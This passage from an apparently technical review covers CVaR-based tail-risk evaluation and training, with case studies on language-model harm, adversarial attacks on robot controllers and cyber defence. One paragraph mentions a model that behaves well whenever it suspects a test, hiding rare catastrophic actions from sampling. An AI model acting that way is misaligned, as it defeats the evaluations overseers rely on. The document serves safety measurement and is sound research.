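Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019) relax this condition in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, assuming only that the average of |loss|^p is finite for some p between 1 and 2. At p = 2, which means finite variance, the error still shrinks like 1/√n. Below 2 it shrinks more slowly, like n^(−(p − 1)/p), so halving it takes 8 times as many tests at p = 1.5 and 64 times as many at p = 1.2.

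Their method for heavy tails ignores any loss above a limit that rises slowly as results come in. This keeps one extreme result from dominating the estimate, but the evaluator has to know in advance a bound on the average p-th power of the loss, which is rarely realistic for a new AI system. The method also discards the results a safety evaluator most wants to read about, so the largest losses should be listed separately.

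### Comparing two systems on the same scenarios

Overlapping confidence intervals don't show that two systems are tied, although evaluators often treat them that way. Suppose two systems have tail scores of 0.50 and 0.60, each with a standard error of 0.04. Their 95% intervals are 0.42 to 0.58 and 0.52 to 0.68, which overlap. These intervals are the same whether or not the two errors are correlated, but the interval for the difference depends on the correlation. If the errors are independent, that interval is −0.01 to 0.21, so the systems could be equal. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because both systems struggle with the same scenarios, it is 0.05 to 0.15 and the difference is clear.

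The paired bootstrap estimates the difference directly:

1. Draw n scenarios at random from the n in the suite, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate both systems' CVaR on this new list. Each system has its own tail, but the list is the same for both.
3. Record the difference.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

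In the original ten-scenario example, system B leads system A by 0.425 at α = 0.2. But a new list of ten drawn by this method leaves out both of A's bad scenarios 10.7% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and A is then ahead. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from −0.20 to 0.45, so ten scenarios are too few to establish that B has the better tail.

Pairing helps CVaR less than it helps the mean, since only scenarios in both systems' tails push the two errors in the same direction. If the systems fail on completely different scenarios, pairing doesn't help.

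Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, compare methods of training four-legged robots to walk on simulated terrain, using a bootstrap interval for the average level-by-level difference between methods. They trained five copies of each robot with every method, because a claim about a training method has to hold for new training runs as well as new levels. Their results also show why "not significantly worse" doesn't mean "equally good". On one robot, the best method had an average success rate of 91.2%. A method with 70.3% was not significantly worse, because its five copies varied so much, while a much more consistent method with 90.2% was significantly worse.

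The bootstrap can only reuse results that the evaluator already has, so a system that passed every test gets an interval of zero width. Its intervals also tend to be too narrow when there are few results in the tail. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) describes a check that draws 10,000 small sets from a set of 200 runs and counts how often the 95% interval from a small set contains the value for all 200. An evaluator with one large test suite could do the same for CVaR before trusting intervals from smaller suites.

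### Scenarios that look bad by chance

When a scenario's score is an average over a few runs, some scenarios score badly by chance, and choosing the worst scenarios picks out these unlucky ones.

Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 0.9 on each of 10,000 levels, and an evaluator runs it ten times on each. The binomial distribution gives the expected number of levels with each result:

| Successes out of 10 | 4 or fewer | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
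|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of levels | 1.5 | 14.9 | 111.6 | 9,872 |

The worst 1% is 100 levels, made up of about 16 with at most five successes and about 84 of those with six. Their average success rate is 58%, although no level is harder than any other. If the evaluator reruns these 100 levels, the agent succeeds 90% of the time. Running every level 100 times instead of ten would still give an average of about 81% for the worst 1%.

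The bias grows as the number of runs falls. Gilewicz and colleagues calculate that with four runs on each of 2,000 levels and a true success rate of 50% on every level, the measured success rate on the worst quarter of levels is only 19%. Taking the best result instead makes the score too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* found that much of one algorithm's apparent improvement over another came from taking a maximum during evaluation.

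The remedy is to select the worst levels on one set of runs and score them on another, as Rutherford and colleagues did with their mazes. This takes few extra runs, because only the worst few percent of levels need them. Gilewicz and colleagues instead split their existing runs into two halves, rank the levels on one half and score them on the other, then swap the halves.

This removes the bad luck from the score, but another bias remains because the selected levels aren't exactly the worst ones, so their true average is higher than that of the actual worst levels. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 levels have a true success rate of 0.5 and the rest have 0.9. The true CVaR over level averages at α = 0.01 is 0.50. With ten runs per level, the selected 1% contains about 66 of the hard levels and 34 ordinary ones that had bad luck.

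| Estimate of CVaR | Value |
|---|---|
| Same runs for selecting and scoring | 0.46 |
| True value | 0.50 |
| Fresh runs for scoring | 0.64 |

The true CVaR for a given suite lies between the expected values of the two estimates. Choosing the worst permitted weights from noisy scores gives too low a result on average, while the true average score under those weights can't be lower than the true CVaR. An evaluator can therefore publish both estimates and treat a wide gap between them as a sign that each scenario needs more runs. With 100 runs per level in this example, both would be about 0.50.

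None of this applies if the evaluator takes CVaR over single runs, because an unlucky run is then an actual bad outcome and belongs in the tail.

### Failures that are missing from the sample

More runs and better intervals don't help with a failure that never occurs in the tests. If a system passes all n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, because a system with that failure rate would pass them all 5% of the time. For 901 prompts, this upper limit is 0.33%. The measured CVaR would be a perfect 1, but at α = 0.05 the true value could be as low as 0.93.

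Some failures are far rarer than this and still matter. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest a catastrophic action, and points out that even billions of samples might not include an input that triggers one. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would be especially hard to catch by sampling. The organisation proposes estimating the probability from the network's internal structure, without finding an example. If a catastrophe required 20 independent internal features to be active at once, each with probability 1/100, its probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰, far too small to measure by testing. In the experiments the paper describes, this approach had not yet beaten importance sampling.

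### Sampling rare harmful answers

Importance sampling makes a rare event more common in the sample, then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Angell and colleagues use it to estimate the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular query.

They first showed how much a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They gave the model 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick it, and counted how many produced at least one answer that an automated judge rated harmful.

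| Model | Single answer, most likely word at each step | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues instead create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers more likely. They sample from this version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the total probability of harmful answers is 1/10,000 in the original and 1/10 in the unsafe version, and their relative probabilities are the same in both. Then 500 samples from the unsafe version contain about 50 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and the estimate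 is 50 × 0.001/500 = 1/10,000. The same number of samples from the original model would most likely contain no harmful answers.

The unsafe version must stay close to the original, because otherwise a few answers with huge weights dominate the estimate. The method therefore blends the two models' probabilities and can switch back to the original after the first part of an answer. It uses a tenth of the queries to choose the settings. Its estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer.

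Small changes in wording had large effects. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 0.19 after a paraphrase that wasn't designed to trick the model. An evaluator who tests only one wording can therefore be wrong by several orders of magnitude, even if the estimate for that wording is precise.

The method requires access to the model's weights, and the judge can make mistakes. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions and on models that don't reason before answering. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to confirm with 10,000 ordinary samples. The estimate will usually be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original can give.

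### From a test suite to a deployment

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model behaves when it receives many more queries than the evaluator tested. It estimates each test query's probability p of producing an unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the ten highest values. For many distributions, extreme value theory predicts that −ln p for the query with the highest p falls by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

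For example, suppose the threshold for the top 1% of queries is p = 0.001 and the threshold for the top 0.1% is p = 0.01. From the first threshold to the second, −ln p falls by one third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Another drop of one third gives p = 0.046 for the worst of 10,000 queries, and a third such drop gives p = 0.13 for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this with queries that asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of suite sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. The average error was still a factor of about 50, because the other forecasts were often much further off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method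 that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling full answers would have taken too much compute. Importance sampling could give better probability estimates. The forecasts also depend on users sending the same kinds of queries as the evaluator did. This is least likely to hold for deliberate misuse, where the potential harm is greatest, because people trying to misuse a model adapt to its defences.

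Both methods estimate the probability of a failure rather than CVaR. Suppose a model fails on one query in a million and scores 1 on the rest. Its CVaR over single answers at α = 0.05 is 0.99998, however many people use it. With a million queries a day, the chance of at least one failure each day is 63%. CVaR suits an operator who could tolerate an occasional failure but not a group of users whom the model serves badly. If a single failure would be a disaster, the operator needs the probability of failure. An operator can also combine the two by using each query's estimated probability of harm as its loss and averaging that loss over the worst 5% of queries.

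## What evaluations scored by CVaR have found

Researchers have used CVaR to compare language models, robot controllers, navigation agents and programs that defend computer networks. In most of these comparisons, ranking the systems by CVaR gave nearly the same order as ranking them by mean. The order changed mainly when systems with similar means failed in different ways. The clearest change came in a study of a simulated network attack, and it conflicts with part of that study's conclusion.

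### Harmful answers from language models

*SHARP*, published in January 2026, made CVaR its main statistic for comparing eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. The prompts came from BEATS, an earlier bias test by the same researchers, which draws partly on a benchmark of questions that invite stereotyped answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 judged every answer without knowing which model had written it. Abhishek and colleagues turned the judgements into one loss per prompt in four steps:

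1. Each judge gives yes/no answers and severity ratings. Fixed formulas convert these into scores between 0 and 1 for four kinds of harm: bias, unfair treatment of groups, ethical problems and unreliable information.
2. For each kind of harm, another formula combines the three judges' scores into a number between their average and their maximum. If the judges rate an answer's bias at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the result is 0.50, while the average would be 0.30.
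3. The four scores are compounded as if they were probabilities of independent failures. If the other three scores are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the combined harm is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.748.
4. A logarithm stretches the top of the scale. The loss in this example is −ln(1 − 0.748), or about 1.38.

The weights in the formulas are value judgements, as the paper acknowledges. For example, severity makes up 65% of the bias score and the number of affected groups makes up 35%.

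The third step is the most questionable because the four harms overlap. A single racist sentence can raise an answer's scores for bias, unfairness and ethics, and an answer that scores 0.5 on all four harms gets a combined score of 0.94. Across all prompts, the average correlation between the harms ranged from 0.64 to 0.89, depending on the model. In each model's worst 5% of prompts it was only 0.01 to 0.48, which Abhishek and colleagues take as support for compounding the scores. But they chose those prompts for their high totals, which itself lowers the correlations, because a prompt with a low bias score can only have a high total if its other scores are high.

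The table gives each model's mean loss and its CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Mean loss | CVaR (worst 5%) | 95% interval for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.31 to 2.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3.15 to 3.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 3.30 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 3.48 to 4.27 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.59 | 3.90 | 3.34 to 4.67 |
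| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 4.07 to 4.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 | 4.95 to 5.61 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 5.11 to 6.49 |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 5.28 to 6.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 | 6.65 to 9.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 6.89 to 10.17 |

A paired bootstrap over prompts separated 44 of the 55 pairs of models by CVaR. Most of the other 11 pairs were neighbours in the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 differ by 0.03, with an interval from −0.89 to 0.65. The two Llama models differ by 0.46, but their tails vary so much that the interval runs from −1.36 to 2.44. Abhishek and colleagues therefore recommend sorting models into risk tiers and treating those within a tier as interchangeable, unless there is another reason to prefer one.

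### What the tail added to the mean

The paper argues that averages conceal large differences in worst-case harm, and its abstract says that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. The table has no such pair, because wherever one model's CVaR is at least twice another's, the first model's mean loss is at least 2.8 times the second's.

The paper also describes the models as further apart in the tail than on average. This is true in absolute terms, since the CVaRs span 6.7 units and the means span 2.0. But in ratios, which the paper uses for its comparisons, the models are further apart on average, because the highest mean is 13.7 times the lowest and the highest CVaR is 5.0 times the lowest.

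gpt-oss-120b ranks seventh and DeepSeek Chat eighth on both mean loss and CVaR, although an appendix calls them a "decision flip", meaning a pair that the two measures rank differently. Their CVaRs differ by 0.45, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.23 to 1.25, so it is unclear which model has the worse tail. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the pair described at the start, change places. Their mean losses differ by 0.014, so the swap could easily be due to chance.

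A much simpler measure, the mean of the combined harm scores before the logarithm, would have given nearly the same ranking as CVaR, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Two other tail measures in the paper correlate with the main ranking slightly less, at 0.97 and 0.96. Abhishek and colleagues reasonably present these correlations as evidence that their ranking is robust, but the correlations also make it harder to argue that the ranking needed CVaR.

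CVaR also didn't separate the models better than the mean did. The 95% intervals for the mean loss don't overlap in 44 of the 55 pairs of models, which is at least as many pairs as CVaR separates. A test that compared the models prompt by prompt on all 901 prompts separated 48 pairs, even after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Unreliable information had the highest average score of the four harms for all eleven models, but in the worst 5% of prompts, bias contributed the most to the loss for eight of them. Bias made up 44% of this tail loss for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 19% for unreliable information. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unreliable information was the largest contributor, at 33%. A developer who looked only at averages would work on factual reliability in every model, even where bias contributed the most to severe harm.

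The reliability of these results depends on the judges. When two judges ranked the same model's answers by harm, their rank correlations averaged between 0.46 and 0.70, depending on the pair of judges and the kind of harm. The ranking of models was much more stable. Removing GPT-5.1 as a judge didn't change it, and removing either of the other judges reversed the order of only three of the 55 pairs of models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both a judge and the model with the best score. Bias towards its own answers could have lowered its loss, but can't explain much of the overall order.

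A model can also score well by refusing to answer, because the evaluation measures harm, not usefulness. The prompts are mainly in English and reflect Western concerns. Each is a single question, so the results are weak evidence of how models behave in long conversations or as agents. The results also depend heavily on the choice of prompts, since differences between prompts accounted for 26% of the variation in loss and differences between models for only 14%.

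### Robot controllers under attack

The scenarios in an evaluation can also be attackers. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, tested agents that control simulated robots while an attacker slightly alters their sensor readings. Each attacker is trained to find the alterations that do the most damage to a particular agent, and how well it learns depends on settings such as its learning rate. They used three attack methods, tried every combination of settings on a grid, and repeated each with three random seeds. This gave 2,328 attackers per agent, compared with the 30 to 200 typical of earlier work.

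The evaluation needed many attackers because a setting that produces a strong attacker against one agent often produces a weak one against another. For one type of attack, the lists of the strongest 5% of 432 settings had little overlap across agents trained by six different methods. An agent can therefore look robust against a small, fixed set of attackers because none of them is strong against it. CVaR avoids part of this problem by using each agent's own worst attackers, but only if the settings tested produce some that are strong against that agent.

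One comparison subjected five agents to 432 attacks each. Agent 5 was the most robust, with no catastrophic returns even against the strongest attacks. But the mean and median both ranked Agent 1 first, even though it failed catastrophically against some attackers. Most of the attack settings produced weak attackers, and Agent 1's good results against those outweighed its failures. Andam and colleagues use this case to argue for reporting the minimum and CVaR.

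Performance without any attacker was an even worse guide. The table gives results for a two-legged robot called Walker2d. The paper proposes the Advis training method, and the other five methods come from earlier work.

| Training method | Return without attack | Return under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 |
| SA-ATLA | 6,132 | 222 |
| SA-Reg | 6,129 | 401 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 |
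| Advis | 4,627 | 2,155 |
| Radial | 3,114 | 543 |

Apart from Radial, the methods rank in reverse order under the strongest attack compared with no attack. Advis also had the best worst-case return on the other two robots in the main tests, and the highest CVaR on both at every α from 0.01 to 0.1.

On Walker2d, the best choice depended on α. Advis had a higher CVaR than SA-Reg up to α = 0.02, and a lower one above that. Two per cent of 2,328 attackers is about 47, so SA-Reg did very badly against a few dozen attackers and better than Advis against many of the others. The ranking also changed with α on the one-legged Hopper robot, in a smaller test with a different learning algorithm. SA-Reg had a higher CVaR than Radial at α = 0.01 (995 against 980) and a lower one at α = 0.05 (999 against 1,016). These gaps are smaller than the standard deviations, so the change in ranking on Hopper may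 be noise.

The researchers chose which settings to include in the grid, so its strongest 2% is not the same as the strongest 2% of real attackers. We can interpret α here as a limit on the attacker's effort. Someone who tries 50 random settings has a 64% chance of finding at least one from the strongest 2%. Advis is the safer choice against an attacker who can make that many attempts. Someone who can try only a few will probably end up with a weaker attack, against which SA-Reg may do better. In a related test on one type of attack, Andam and colleagues found that up to 56 random settings never produced a stronger attacker than the full grid.

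The tail in this study covers attackers but not unlucky episodes. For each attacker, the researchers ran 1,000 episodes and took the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters. If a robot fell over in a fifth of its episodes against every attacker, its score wouldn't reflect those falls. The researchers also chose each training method's settings based on how well its agents performed against the full set of attackers, then reported results on the same set, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

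Tests this thorough take a lot of computation. Running all the attackers against the six methods took about 8,300 hours of processor time for each robot, not including the search for good training settings.

### Navigation agents on their worst levels

Rutherford and colleagues introduced their maze test in 2024 to replace small sets of hand-drawn levels. They objected that such sets are arbitrary. The sets also don't test whether agents can cope with the worst solvable levels, which is the main claim made for many training methods. The new protocol scores each agent on fresh runs of its own worst levels. They averaged the results over five or ten agents per training method.

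The methods differ in how they choose levels for training. The simplest, domain randomisation, uses random levels. Prioritised Level Replay returns to levels where the agent's estimated regret is high, and ACCEL also makes small changes to those levels. The paper's own method, Sampling for Learnability, selects levels that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. A level's learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on it, so learnability is highest when p is 50%.

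In a simulated robot navigation task, all the methods had similar success rates over the full set of levels. On the worst levels, Sampling for Learnability succeeded clearly more often than the others over a wide range of α. The one exception was a method that used the true regret and trained only on solvable levels, which matched it. That method isn't practical in most tasks because the true regret is unknown.

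In Minigrid, a simpler maze game, most methods performed about equally well on the hand-drawn levels, but Sampling for Learnability was again ahead on the worst sampled levels. In XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and goals also vary, it had the best CVaR and the best average return.

CVaR didn't change the winner in these tests, since Sampling for Learnability was also slightly ahead on average success in the navigation task and in Minigrid. It widened the lead, but part of the increase is arithmetic. When agents solve nearly every level, most of their failures fall within the tail. CVaR then magnifies both the gap in average success and the sampling error, as it does with pass/fail results, so a wider gap isn't necessarily stronger evidence.

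The gap also depended on which levels the generator produced. When Rutherford and colleagues repeated the test on levels with at most half the usual number of obstacles, Sampling for Learnability kept its lead in robot navigation, where steering is difficult even in open space. In Minigrid the methods performed almost equally, and some did slightly better than Sampling for Learnability at small α.

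They also compared methods level by level, with a chart that counts how many levels one method solves, say, 90% of the time and the other 40% of the time. The chart gives information that two separate CVaRs can't, because two agents can have the same CVaR while failing on completely different levels. An operator might then do better by using both agents.

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) later applied the protocol to Minigrid, with ten training runs per method. Gilewicz and colleagues adapted it for four-legged robots in 2026, using the worst quarter of levels. In the simulation described earlier, their method of splitting the runs gave an estimate of 49%, when the true success rate was 50%.

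Gilewicz and colleagues also improved the level-by-level comparison by calculating how large the differences between two agents would be if both had the same true success rate on every level. With only a few attempts per level, two equally good agents will differ on many levels by luck. Only larger differences than those expected from luck suggest that the agents have different strengths.

Checking whether rough terrain is passable is harder than checking whether a maze has a route to the goal. The quadruped study therefore also reports average success on levels that at least one agent passed. This removes impossible levels, but it makes the score depend on which methods are compared. Adding one very good method can bring in difficult levels that all the others fail, which lowers their scores.

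### Defending a simulated network

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, studied agents that defend computer networks against an automated attacker. They wanted to know how the reward an agent receives in training affects the defence it learns. Most simulators use dense rewards, with separate penalties for many kinds of damage and for costly actions such as restoring a computer. The researchers compared these with sparse rewards, which give the agent a point only when the network is in a particular state:

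- The sparse positive reward gives +1 when the attacker controls no computers. In the more complex of the two simulators, the attacker must also be in the part of the network that holds ordinary users' machines.
- The sparse negative reward gives −1 in the worst state, such as when the attacker controls every computer or disrupts the main server.
- The combined sparse reward uses both.

Agents trained on different rewards can't be compared by the rewards they earn, so Bates and colleagues compared them by the number of compromised computers at each step. This number includes computers that the attacker took over and the defender cleaned up within the same step, which the simulators' scores leave out. If the attacker held three computers during a step but only two at the end, the count is three. They trained 25 agents for each reward and setting, tested them over 1,000 episodes, and reported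 both the average count and the average over the worst 5%.

In the Yawning Titan simulator, with 2 to 50 computers connected in a line, the combined sparse reward was best by both the mean and CVaR. It averaged 2.00 compromised computers overall and 2.16 in the worst 5%, compared with 6.21 and 6.52 for the most elaborate dense reward. When the agents used the standard learning algorithm PPO and could place decoys, the mean and CVaR ranked all five rewards in the same order, both overall and at each of the five network sizes.

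The tail was so close to the average because the episodes varied little. The attacker followed a fixed strategy, its attacks never failed, and each episode's score was already an average over 100 steps.

MiniCAGE, the second simulator, has 13 computers in three parts of a company network. The tail gave a different ranking here. The table includes DQN, a second learning algorithm. Lower counts are better.

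| Reward used in training | Mean, PPO | Worst 5%, PPO | Mean, DQN | Worst 5%, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 1.29 | 3.11 | 1.48 | 2.97 |
| Combined sparse | 1.35 | 2.93 | 1.51 | 2.85 |
| Simulator's default (dense) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 1.57 | 2.32 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 | 3.64 | 2.75 | 3.65 |

The first three rewards rank in the opposite order in the tail. This reversal occurs with both learning algorithms, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one set of training runs. The means of these three rewards differ by at most 0.12, but in the tail the default reward scores higher than the sparse positive reward by 1.09 for PPO and 0.65 for DQN.

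Agents trained with the sparse positive reward kept the attacker mostly on ordinary users' machines. Those trained with the default reward let the attacker spend much more time on the company's more important computers but almost always stopped it from disrupting the main server. Disruptions averaged 0.03 per episode with the default reward, 0.28 with the sparse positive reward and 2.56 with the combined one.

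Bates and colleagues attribute the sparse rewards' worse tail to these disruptions, and suggest that more tuning might fix it. They also argue that a defence that sacrifices important computers to save one server would be unacceptable in a real network. They may be right about that, but it is an argument about what the loss should measure. Their count weights a receptionist's laptop and the main server equally, so neither its mean nor its CVaR can show which defence a company should prefer.

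The paper recommends sparse rewards by default, partly because it considers them less risky. The Yawning Titan results support that claim, but the MiniCAGE results contradict it. The paper's separate recommendation that researchers report CVaR along with measures of training consistency has better support. Reporting only the MiniCAGE means would have hidden the default reward's main advantage.

Two problems make the tail figures less certain. The paper defines the worst 5% over repeated runs of a trained agent, but an appendix describes it as the worst 5% of agents, which would be barely more than one agent out of 25. In Yawning Titan, when the defenders had no decoys, two worst-case figures are better than the corresponding means (4.99 against 5.11, and 9.43 against 9.55). The average of the worst results can't be better than the average of all results, so these entries either contain a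 mistake or come from different runs.

### When the tail changed the order

Dividing a system's CVaR by its mean loss shows how concentrated its losses are in the tail. For losses that are never negative, the ratio ranges from 1, when every result is the same, to 1/α, when all the loss is in the tail. At α = 0.05, the maximum is 20.

| Evaluation | CVaR divided by mean loss | Change in the order |
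|---|---|---|
| Yawning Titan, Bates and colleagues (PPO, with decoys) | 1.05 to 1.08 | None |
| MiniCAGE, Bates and colleagues (PPO) | 1.3 to 2.4 | Top three reversed |
| Language models, Abhishek and colleagues | 3.9 to 10.7 | One neighbouring pair |

Ranking by CVaR instead of the mean reverses the order of two systems when the one with the lower mean has a higher ratio of CVaR to mean, and the ratios differ by a larger factor than the means do. In MiniCAGE, the ratio for the sparse positive reward is 1.68 times the ratio for the default reward, while the default reward's mean is only 1.09 times as high, so their order reverses. The language models' ratios differ more than that, but their means differ by even larger factors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 2.7 times the ratio of Llama 3.1 405B, but Llama's mean loss is 13.7 times Claude's, so Claude still has the lower CVaR.

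Ranking by CVaR is therefore most likely to reverse a ranking by mean score when two systems have similar means but fail in different ways, as with two network defences that protect different computers. A reversal is less likely between a generally strong model and a generally weak one, because the weak model tends to do worse on both ordinary and difficult prompts. Robot controllers are an exception, since some training methods trade performance in normal conditions for robustness against attackers.

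All four main studies argue for paying attention to the tail, so the researchers had good reason to highlight any reversals they found. Reversals may be even rarer in evaluations by researchers who weren't looking for them. But once an evaluator has a score for every scenario, calculating CVaR takes almost no extra work, and the MiniCAGE reversal would not have shown up without it.

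## Training agents and language models on their worst outcomes

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It plays an episode, such as one game or one drive, and receives a reward at each step, which can be negative. The sum of these rewards is the episode's return. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and it usually assigns a probability to each available action. Chance affects both the agent's actions and their consequences, so one policy produces many different returns. Ordinary training aims to maximize the mean return over all episodes, whereas CVaR training aims to maximize the mean return over the worst fraction α of them.

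AdaCVaR reweights a fixed dataset, but the episodes an agent experiences change whenever its policy changes. The training method therefore has to estimate how a policy change would affect the tail of worst outcomes.

### A gradient from the worst episodes

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives a short derivation. For a return R,

CVaR = max over t of [ t − (1/α) E max(t − R, 0) ],

where E is the average over episodes. The best threshold is the quantile ν at which the worst fraction α begins. The expression is nearly flat around its maximum, so we can hold the threshold at ν while working out the effect of a small change in the policy.

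An episode's probability is the product of the policy's probabilities for each action and the environment's probabilities for what happens next. Only the policy's probabilities depend on its parameters. If π(aⱼ | sⱼ) is the probability of taking action aⱼ in situation sⱼ, the gradient of the logarithm of the episode's probability is therefore the sum of ∇ ln π(aⱼ | sⱼ) over the steps. This gives

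∇CVaR = (1/α) E[ min(R − ν, 0) × Σⱼ ∇ ln π(aⱼ | sⱼ) ].

In practice the agent plays N episodes, takes the return ranked αN from the bottom as ν, and averages the expression in brackets. Episodes with returns above ν contribute nothing. When a return is below ν, R − ν is negative, so the update makes the actions the agent took in that episode less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the return is below ν.

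Tamar and colleagues derived the same formula by differentiating the tail average directly. They warn against the shortcut of applying an ordinary policy gradient to the worst episodes, which leaves out ν. If every return lies between 100 and 110, the shortcut multiplies the gradients of the worst episodes by about 100. Because this multiplier is positive, it makes the actions in those episodes more likely.

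They used the correct formula to train a Tetris controller. Clearing one, two, three or four lines at once earned 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, which rewards a player for building a tall stack and waiting. Each update used 1,000 games, with α = 0.05. Compared with ordinary training, CVaR training produced a lower average score but a better score over the worst 5% of games. The largest difference in play was that the CVaR controller did more to avoid wells, which are deep gaps that score well when a piece fills them but raise the stack in the meantime.

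### What the worst episodes leave out

At α = 0.05, the agent learns from only the worst 5% of the episodes it plays. Tamar and colleagues also trained with α = 0.01 and 200 games per update, which leaves two games in the tail. The better game's score sets the threshold, so that game contributes nothing and each update depends on the worse game alone. Importance sampling of bad games more than doubled the speed of learning.

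The discarded episodes also include the successes. An agent may find a good strategy by chance early in training, but if the result is outside the tail, the update doesn't use it. Greenberg and colleagues named this problem "blindness to success" in 2022. The agent learns which actions to avoid and finds better ones only indirectly, as the bad ones become less likely.

In some tasks the agent learns nothing. Suppose an agent loses one point per step in a maze and, before training, usually runs out of time after 100 steps. Every episode in the tail then has a return of −100, so R − ν is zero for all of them and the gradient is zero.

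### Capping returns

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the episodes but reduces any return R above a cap C to C. The agent then maximises the average of min(R, C) by ordinary reinforcement learning. A successful episode still counts as better than a failed one, but all returns at or above the cap count equally.

Maximising the average of min(R, C) gives a policy with the best CVaR if the cap C is the quantile of R at the CVaR level under such a policy. Since min(R, C) equals C − max(C − R, 0), maximising its average is the same as maximising the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression with the threshold fixed at C. With this cap, the policy with the best CVaR reaches the highest value the expression can take. Any other policy that reaches the same value must have an equally good CVaR, because the expression never exceeds a policy's CVaR.

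The developer doesn't know the best policy's quantile in advance, so the algorithm moves the cap towards the current policy's quantile after each update. It also sets a minimum for the cap, which prevents the flat tails that make the gradient vanish. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe minimum, because it can't exceed the best policy's CVaR, which can't exceed the best policy's quantile. Mead and colleagues often use the CVaR of a policy that does nothing, or a value slightly above it.

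To give the agent feedback before the end of the episode, the method replaces each reward with the change in the capped running total. With a cap of 10, an agent that has collected 8 and then earns 5 receives a reward of only 2.

Their betting game shows why the cap matters. The agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. The return is the number of tokens gained or lost, and α is 0.2. The figures below are exact for three simple strategies.

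| Strategy | Average gain | Average gain in the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Bet nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Bet a quarter of the tokens each time | 21.0 | 1.2 |
| Bet everything each time | 252.4 | −16 |

Betting everything maximises the average, but it loses all the tokens in 74% of games. An agent trained with the plain CVaR gradient learned to bet almost nothing, and its CVaR was close to zero. Return capping reached a clearly higher CVaR with all three minimum caps that Mead and colleagues tried. A version of the CVaR gradient based on the PPO algorithm also did worse than return capping.

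An agent with a good CVaR at α = 0.2 can still lose everything in this game. If the agent could stake any amount, its best strategy would end with 46.5 tokens after at least four wins and with nothing otherwise. This strategy gains an average of 7.5 tokens in the worst fifth of games, but it loses everything in 9.9% of all games. An operator who can't accept that risk needs a smaller α.

In a second test, a robot could reach its goal by a short path past a guard or by a longer detour. The guard was present in a fifth of episodes and imposed a random penalty averaging 32 points. Each method had six training runs at α = 0.05.

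| Method | Learned the detour | Learned the short path | Never learned to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR gradient with PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Return capping had a smaller advantage in other tasks. In a road-navigation task, six of the PPO version's eight runs learned to reach the goal, and those six did about as well as return capping. In a simpler maze, the PPO version also learned the detour every time, but needed about twice as many steps.

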